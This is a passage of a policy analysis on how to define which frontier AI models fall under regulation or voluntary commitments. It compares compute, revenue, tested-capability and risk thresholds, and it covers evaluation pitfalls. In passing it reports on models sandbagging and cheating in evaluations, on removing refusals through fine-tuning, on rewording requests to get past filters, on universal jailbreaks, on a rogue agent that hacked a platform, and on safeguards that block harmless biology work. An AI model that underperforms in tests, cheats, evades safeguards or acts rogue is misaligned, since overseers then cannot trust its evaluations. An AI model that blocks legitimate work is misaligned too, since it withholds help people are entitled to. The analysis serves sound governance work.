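Better methods and data keep increasing what developers can get from the same compute. Hooker reports that the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Some of her evidence compares models by parameter count, which exaggerates the effect because small models now train on much more text than they used to. But the effect remains when models are compared by compute. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms the far larger Falcon 180B. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took roughly five times as much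 compute.

**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of the smaller model's training tokens. Generating them takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings the student's total to 4.4 × 10²⁴. The EU guidelines don't count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher, so the student stays below the threshold.

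New York's original law tried to deal with this by explicitly covering distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, which California's law did not do, according to a comparison on JD Supra. That clause would still not have covered this student, which would cost about $3 million to train at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The amended law defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ limit, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

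In reinforcement learning after pretraining, a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning of all kinds usually added about 1% to pretraining compute, and they knew of only one case above 14%, so it was reasonable to ignore. A year later, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". If a model takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and the same again in reinforcement learning, it exceeds California's limit only because the law counts both stages.

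Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the era of progress through pretraining was ending, with serious consequences for rules based on pretraining compute. Even if pretraining continues to yield progress, the same problem arises when a growing share of a model's ability comes from other stages, because two models with equal pretraining can then differ widely in ability.

A model often does better if it uses more computation when it runs, either by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and selecting the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining, including some of these techniques, can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the smaller model, that would be equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU limit. A count of training compute can't include this additional computation, because users decide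 how much to use after release.

A single compute threshold also suits some fields better than others. Biological models generally need less compute than language models, so the 2023 order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that one such model soon exceeded it about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. She also notes that a developer could easily avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, in which case the general threshold of 10²⁶ would apply.

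Training compute also does not reflect a model's safeguards. If a developer trains one model to refuse dangerous requests and leaves an otherwise identical model without that training, the two take almost the same amount of compute to train.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have set them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects to the numbers as well as the measure. No government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another figure, and when she wrote, no deployed model met the higher one. She thinks researchers can't predict which abilities appear at which scale well enough to know where to set a limit.

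She would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify a regulator and examine their models more closely. The results of that examination would then determine most of the safeguards. They point out that other fields use similar filters. EU law, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks to society.

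This answer works well when the limit covers a harmless model, because the developer runs some tests, finds nothing and goes no further. It helps much less with the models Hooker worries about most. A model below the limit never reaches the second stage, so nobody has to test the distilled student, however accurate the tests are.

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later, and by the following year several developers had moved large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Heim and Koessler also recognised that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower a compute limit over time. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and reassuring test results are reasons to raise it.

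Hooker's alternatives have problems too. A threshold set at a percentile also changes over time, and a company cannot calculate an index that includes performance until it has a model to test.

Compute is therefore a sound basis for duties that must start early, such as securing a training run or booking evaluators, but low compute should not excuse a finished model from testing. The AI Act allows some flexibility, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute limit and a developer can contest the classification of one above it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to go further and have federal experts develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

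### When a modified model counts as new

The EU also uses compute to decide who is responsible for a model after someone changes it, which product names don't settle. Responsibility depends on who makes the change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further development by the original developer, such as fine-tuning, never creates a new model, so the developer's existing duties continue. A company therefore can't escape or restart its duties by changing a version number.

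A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of the relevant EU limit instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk also takes on the duties for systemic risk.

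For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training all the parameters on another 10 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of that threshold. To cross it, the company would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens.

The European Commission acknowledges few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It chose a fraction so that the same amount of new data would count equally for large and small models. Its *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold lets most businesses adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

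The EU's one-third compute threshold is a sensible way to protect small businesses, but it is a weak measure of danger. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a short run can be enough to remove a model's refusals. A company could do that to an open-weight model and remain far below the threshold. Under the EU guidelines, the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A voluntary scheme could use that test directly and keep the one-third rule as a backstop.

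California, by contrast, adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a slightly altered version of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is still a frontier model. But a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On a natural reading, a small firm that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model therefore has none of a frontier developer's duties.

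### Criteria based on the developer

SB 53 sets developers' duties according to both training compute and revenue. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer. It must then also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

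The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But it conceded in its findings that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

Revenue is easy to audit, but it measures sales rather than AI development. A well-funded start-up could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it sells anything. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated that company as large, because it counted developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The two states now share a definition, but compute spending was closer to the activity they wanted to regulate. Because the revenue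 test uses the previous year's figures, a fast-growing company may also not count as large until up to a year after its revenue passes the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

Several serious risks belong to a company as a whole, which is one reason to favour this approach. Thieves may want a company's research methods as much as any model's weights. Its staff may rely on unreleased models to write code or run experiments, and weak internal security puts all its models at risk. A company can also spread its work over many models, none of which passes a compute limit. If the rule covers the company, nobody has to decide whether each update counts as a new model before assessing how well the company manages its risks.

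Company-wide scope suits voluntary commitments particularly well because companies are the ones that sign them. Signing already determines which developers are covered, so drafters only have to decide how much of each company's work the commitments apply to.

But a rule about developers still has to define which ones it covers. For instance, a proposal in Lawfare for an industry self-regulatory body would bind "all frontier AI developers". In California, whether a developer fits that phrase would depend on the compute used to train a single model.

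Five invented cases show how the criteria differ:

| Case | Compute above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | SB 53's heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large AI company keeps a 2 × 10²⁶ model for internal use | In | In | In |
| The same company releases a distilled model of 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Out | In | Out |
| A start-up with little revenue trains a 1.5 × 10²⁶ model | In | Out | Out |
| A supermarket chain trains a small model to forecast sales | Out | In | Out |
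| A small firm removes the refusals from an open-weight model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Out | Out | Out |

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both tests, and only for their frontier models. This excludes the supermarket chain, but also the start-up and the distilled model. A voluntary scheme could instead cover developers that meet *either* test, and replace revenue with spending on AI development so that the supermarket chain stays out. It would then cover the first three cases.

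It would still miss the small firm. Removing the refusals takes little money or compute, so the change shows up in neither measure. Someone would have to test the altered model to discover it.

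## Scope by tested capability

Testing can find a dangerous model that took little money or compute to make. Under Executive Order 14409, whether a model is covered depends only on how well it can hack in tests. The scope rule contains no product name, compute figure or revenue limit.

### How the order designates a model

Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials met the deadline in early August.

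A developer that takes part goes through five steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development qualifies.
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
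4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public gets the model later. The order sets no length for the partner stage. That stage is partly meant to give defenders a head start, and another section tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites OpenAI's two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 as evidence that nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends.

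The order is ambiguous about the third step. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director right after a clause about setting the threshold, so the phrase could refer to setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the phrase to mean both.

A developer may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The NSA can test a released model much as any customer can, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased one. If a developer refuses to take part, its model would probably be designated only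 after release, too late for the early access that designation is meant to trigger.

Models that a company keeps for its own use are another weak point, because the government's access is timed from a planned release, which these models don't have. The America First Policy Institute wants officials to make clear that any system above the threshold is subject to disclosure at any stage of development.

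A "covered frontier model" need not be near the frontier overall. The order does not compare a model with other models or require general ability, so an old model could qualify, as could a small one trained only to break into networks. The classified threshold may cover fewer models, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one planned exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

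Under the order, only cyber capability determines whether a model is covered. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would be excluded, as would the 2022 chemistry model that proposed nerve agents. The Congressional Research Service warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage, and the order's wording creates this one.

The cyber-only rule may also cover general-purpose models that are very good at biology, since dangerous abilities may develop together. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. But the order does not require a biology test at any stage, so a model that crossed the cyber threshold would be tested only for its cyber abilities. The rule could also miss specialised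 models, which may be very good at biology without being good at hacking.

### From a harm to a cut-off

Turning a capability test into a scope rule takes five choices, and each can change which models the rule covers.

"Cyberattack" is too broad a harm to test, so a drafter has to pick something narrower, such as a criminal group breaking into a company's network and stealing its data.

Testers can't have a model attack a real company, so they use stand-ins. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where the model has to find and complete a chain of steps.

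To find out the most a model can do, testers give it suitable tools and instructions, plenty of computation and several attempts, which is called elicitation. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16. AISI scores its cyber ranges on the average single attempt, while OpenAI gives models 16 attempts at its own, so a cut-off written for one set of results would not be valid for the other.

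**The baseline.** A raw score means little until somebody compares it with what people can do. One method is to measure how long skilled people take on the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple version of the underlying curve is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of four hours and a *k* of 1 succeeds 50% of the time on four-hour tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore four hours at 50% reliability but one hour at 80%, so a rule that covers models "with a two-hour horizon" has to specify the reliability level.

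The other method measures uplift directly by giving some people the model and others only existing tools. Suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with internet search, 18% with a chatbot already on the market, and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over internet search but only two over the existing chatbot.

The last choice is the cut-off, the score at which a model comes into scope. It depends on how much harm the drafters will tolerate and what coverage costs, so no test can settle it. The earlier calculation of *p*, *r*, *L* and *c* weighs the same factors.

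### The thresholds in company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI developers as of December 2025. Nine of the policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, contained capability thresholds. These thresholds mostly determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but a voluntary commitment could use the same wording to define which models it covers.

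The table paraphrases a selection. Where a policy has several levels, it gives the first one that calls for markedly stronger protection.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them | No fixed threshold, but a promise to keep investigating |
| OpenAI | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically |
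| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | Enables a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably | Enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their use |
| Magic | Enables a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to make a new threat | Cuts an expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |
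| xAI | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | No numerical threshold |

The policies cover fairly similar dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but differ much more in the baseline they use. The typical biological threshold involves a person with little training.

OpenAI compares its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, while Amazon uses "other publicly available research or tools", which improve every year. In the laboratory example, the new model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, because the rival chatbot already provides most of the help. Amazon's wording makes sense if the aim is to measure how much one more release adds to the danger. As a rule for deciding which models are covered, it has the same flaw as other relative thresholds, which is that a model as dangerous as one already on the market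 may escape coverage.

xAI's figure measures something else altogether. A low answer rate on restricted questions could mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and refuses to share it. This is a reasonable check before deployment, but it would leave a very capable model out of scope as long as its refusals held.

Most of the other thresholds are descriptions rather than scores. Microsoft prefers descriptions because they are flexible while knowledge of the risks is still developing, but somebody has to decide whether a given result fits them. For example, Microsoft rates a model's autonomy "high" if it can, among other things, complete a range of generalist tasks worth several days of human work. METR found in November 2026 that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, or more than three working days. But those were largely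 software tasks with checkable answers, and the models failed half the time on tasks of that length. Honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether the models met Microsoft's threshold.

Magic's cyber threshold is easier to check because it includes numbers. In one version, the threshold is met if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. But no one can run that experiment, and "substantial" is open to argument.

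The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is useful because a company must describe the next tier before it has a model that reaches it and is scheduled for launch.

### What the tests found in Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the best public example of what a cyber threshold would have to detect. Anthropic described a leap in hacking skill and, through Project Glasswing, limited access to organisations securing their own software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got similar scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found that the answer depended on the skill, the version and the test.

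Epoch AI distinguished two skills that an attacker needs: vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack.

Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months).

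The sceptics had been misled for two reasons. Some early results came from an internal checkpoint, a snapshot saved during development, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Glasswing partners received in April. Several of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were also nearly saturated, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum, so the results could not show how far apart the two were. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap.

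Both problems also apply to a scope rule. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask about a model "under development". If it submits an early checkpoint that officials find just below the threshold, the version it releases a few weeks later may reach that threshold.

The evidence on discovering vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability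 and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's advantages there were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. These advantages can still matter in practice because they reduce the time people spend checking reports.

A threshold based on exploit development could therefore have separated Mythos Preview from most earlier models. One based on vulnerability discovery might have covered many of those models too, or missed Mythos Preview if officials had set it high enough to exclude them. The order's phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" could mean either skill.

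Choosing a cut-off also requires knowing the highest score a model can achieve on the benchmark. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but the paper estimates that only 60–70% of them permit the required kind of attack. Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A rule covering models that score above 70% might therefore never apply to any model, even though the threshold seems moderate.

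### Where tests go wrong

The UK's AI Security Institute tested leading models with much larger computing budgets than usual on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields. It found that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate models' abilities, especially those of newer models. Larger budgets also made the apparent rate of progress faster. Time horizons on cyber tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

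This error is a problem for a voluntary scheme because a company can stay out of scope by testing on a small budget. Larger budgets cost more, and AISI notes that a reliable estimate also takes many tasks and repeated runs. A cut-off should therefore specify a minimum budget, and perhaps require companies to raise it until the score stops improving.

Another problem is that models can saturate a test. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take a person up to 12 hours. Such a result is good evidence that a model is above a low cut-off, but it cannot show whether the model is above a high one or which of two tiers it belongs in.

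The same happened with METR's software tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a commitment covered models with horizons above 24 hours, that test could not have settled whether it covered Opus 4.6. Near the ceiling, the result also starts to depend on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

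The human baseline is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version. This supports using the trend for forecasting, but a scope rule depends on the horizon of a particular model, which is less reliable than the trend.

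Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two models with almost the same ability can have very different horizons within this two-to-30-minute range, so it is a poor place for a cut-off.

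Some models may also hold back when they suspect a test. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, lists "sandbagging" as a subject for research, meaning that a model performs significantly differently in a safety or capability evaluation than under real conditions. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also caught many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. Such a review works only if the tester can see the model's reasoning and that reasoning is a fair record of how the model reached its answers. An outside tester with ordinary customer access may see only the final answers.

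Even an accurate score may not match what happens in a real attack. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, but the network had no active defences. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut it out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly cautions that its software tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

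Those differences suggest that tests exaggerate the danger, but others suggest that they understate it. Most tests measure what a model does alone, while a criminal can work alongside it, correct its mistakes and choose its targets. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct such models and check their output. A model that fails a fully automated test could therefore still be very useful to a skilled attacker, and this is a good reason to include some tests of people and models working together.

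All these problems get worse as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's attempt to keep up by using longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks make the human baseline expensive. Fifty 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one person. Cotra notes that the human times for long tasks are more often estimates than measurements.

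Open-ended tasks are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and progress there may not carry over to work that depends on judgment. A commitment that used only checkable tasks would measure the fastest-growing skills well but provide little evidence about dangers that depend on skills such as choosing a promising line of research.

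### Margins, several tests and retesting

None of this makes capability testing useless. A drafter can allow for known errors by setting the cut-off below the point where danger begins.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's software tasks. Measurements might be too low by a factor of 2.3, so the cut-off for coverage should be lowered to about 17 hours. METR's latest estimate is that horizons double every 3.6 months. If the developer retests only that often, its models' horizons could double between tests, so the cut-off should be halved to just under nine hours. On Cotra's figures, that cut-off would have covered Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but not the earlier Opus 4.5, at about five.

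With this margin, the commitments cover many models that are still safe, and the margin may still be too small. It is based on ordinary progress, but Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of its trend. A wide margin is easier to accept if the first requirements are light. A model that crosses the early threshold might need only a fuller test, with restrictions on release reserved for a higher threshold.

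Using several tests for each harm reduces the risk that one bad test decides the result. If each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of the three will do so 27% of the time.

In reality the errors are not independent, because a small testing budget or a model that deliberately underperforms would lower all three scores together. The tests should therefore be of different kinds. For cyberattacks, a commitment could combine an exploit benchmark, a simulated network with active defences and a trial in which people use the model. It should cover any model that gets a high result on at least one of them. Epoch AI's index is good for comparing models over time, but because it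 is an average, it can hide a single dangerous skill.

Testing every model this thoroughly would be expensive. LawAI, a legal research institute, would therefore filter models by training compute first, as would Heim and Koessler. De Mooy also wants a public screen that developers can check before training ends, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. To avoid missing the distilled models described earlier, a scheme could give models below the compute limit a short automated test, then run the full set on any that do unexpectedly well.

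A model may need retesting because its capabilities can change after the first test. More training can add skills, and better tools or larger budgets can let an unchanged model do more. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same product name as the previous one, completed all of AISI's attack simulations. Nine of the 12 policies in METR's survey specify when or how often to evaluate models. Executive Order 14409 does not, although officials may have added such a provision to the unpublished framework. A fixed interval is easy to monitor, but models often need a new test between dates. A workable rule would require a new test after any substantial training and before any wider release, and a yearly test for models that remain in use.

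## Scope by assessed risk

A scope rule based on assessed risk depends first on what a model can do, then on who will use it, for what purpose and with what protections. The factors beyond capability matter because a model gets the same score on a capability test whether one company keeps it on private servers or anyone can download it, but the danger is very different.

### What risk adds to capability

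A dangerous skill does harm only if someone who wants to misuse it can get access to the model. A model that finds software flaws is much safer with 50 vetted security teams than on a public website. The number of people who would misuse a model depends on the type of harm. Many criminals want to steal money online, but very few people want to start an epidemic. Safeguards stop some of those who try. The risk also depends on how severe the harm from each successful misuse would be, and how much of it people could already do with existing tools.

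The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats most of these factors as possible sources of risk. They include how the developer releases a model, how many people use it, how easily attackers can remove its guardrails, and how many malicious actors have the means and motive to misuse it.

Companies have often neglected the likelihood of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that developers setting capability thresholds seemed to focus on whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also make them too loose if developers overlook a modest ability that thousands of people can use without restriction.

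### A formula for added harm

A simple formula combines these factors for one kind of misuse over a year:

*Added harm* = attempts × uplift in success × share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop × severity

Attempts are occasions when someone tries to cause the harm with the model's help. Uplift here means the uplift when the safeguards do not stop the attempt. Severity is the average harm per successful attempt.

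Two models with invented numbers show why the order of danger can differ from the order of capability:

| | New closed model | Older open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uplift in success | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share that safeguards fail to stop | 5% | 100% |
| Extra successes | 1 | 5 |

The older, open model gives an attacker a quarter as much help as the newer, closed one, but it adds five times as much harm because users can remove its safeguards. If each successful attack causes $10 million of harm, the open model adds $50 million of harm and the closed model adds $10 million. A capability rule that applies to models with an uplift above 1% would cover the closed model but not the open one.

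This result depends heavily on the safeguards stopping 95% of attempts. If they stopped only 75%, the two models would be equally harmful, and below that the closed model would be worse. The 95% also has to apply to whole attempts, not single requests. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, an attacker who rewords the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

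The formula leaves out some of the ways a model can help attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes a higher chance of success from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year without a model and succeed 5% of the time, for 50 successes. With an unguarded model, they make 1,200 attempts and succeed 7% of the time, for 84. The model has added 34 successes, but the formula gives only 24 (1,200 × 2%). It omits the ten successes that the 200 extra attempts would have produced even at the old 5% rate.

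The formula also assumes that somebody intends harm, so it does not fit accidents. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, mentions a rogue OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For such risks, an assessor could replace attempts with the number of tasks people give the model, and uplift with the chance that the model does something harmful during a task.

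### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how models with similar abilities can pose different risks. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. It also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 would go to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

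The restriction on Mythos Preview reduced the number of attempts by keeping most attackers away from it. Fable 5 is open to everyone, so it relies on classifiers to stop attempts. These separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for efforts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers a classifier may still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, so the remaining uplift can be above zero.

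A risk-based rule can distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 only if it assesses each release, including its safeguards and intended users, as well as the underlying model, because a test of the model alone cannot tell them apart.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards prevented any progress on its cyber evaluations, though those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. It also reported that participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets around safeguards on many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

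These results are good evidence that the safeguards stop casual misuse. They provide much less evidence about what a well-funded group could achieve in six months, so an assessor should not enter zero in the formula.

The safeguards also trigger on some harmless requests, because Anthropic tuned them cautiously. On average, they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. They limit biologists more than most users, because Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

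Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it. A company can change a risk decision this way only while it controls the weights.

### Risk before or after safeguards

A scope rule can use a model's risk before safeguards or the residual risk after them. The choice can change which of two models ranks as riskier. Before safeguards, the hypothetical closed model adds 20 successes a year and the open one adds five. After safeguards, the closed model adds one and the open model still adds five.

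Counting safeguards brings the rule closer to the harm people will actually suffer. It also gives companies a reason to invest in protection. If two companies build equally capable models and only one blocks most misuse, treating both the same doesn't reward the careful company. Counting safeguards also lets evaluators spend more time on the careless one.

But a developer that wants to escape coverage can then dispute the estimated share of attempts that its safeguards stop. Raising that estimate from 90% to 99% cuts the estimated harm tenfold, and outsiders may find the higher figure hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that safeguards fail less than 0.1% of the time, testers would need about 3,000 realistic attempts without a single failure, and the result would apply only to the methods they tried.

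Safeguards can also lapse if they take a model out of the scope of the commitment that keeps them in place. If a company shows that its filters work and the model leaves scope, the company is no longer committed to maintaining the filters, retesting them against new attacks or reporting that they have failed. The model should come back into scope if the filters fail, but nobody may be checking whether they have.

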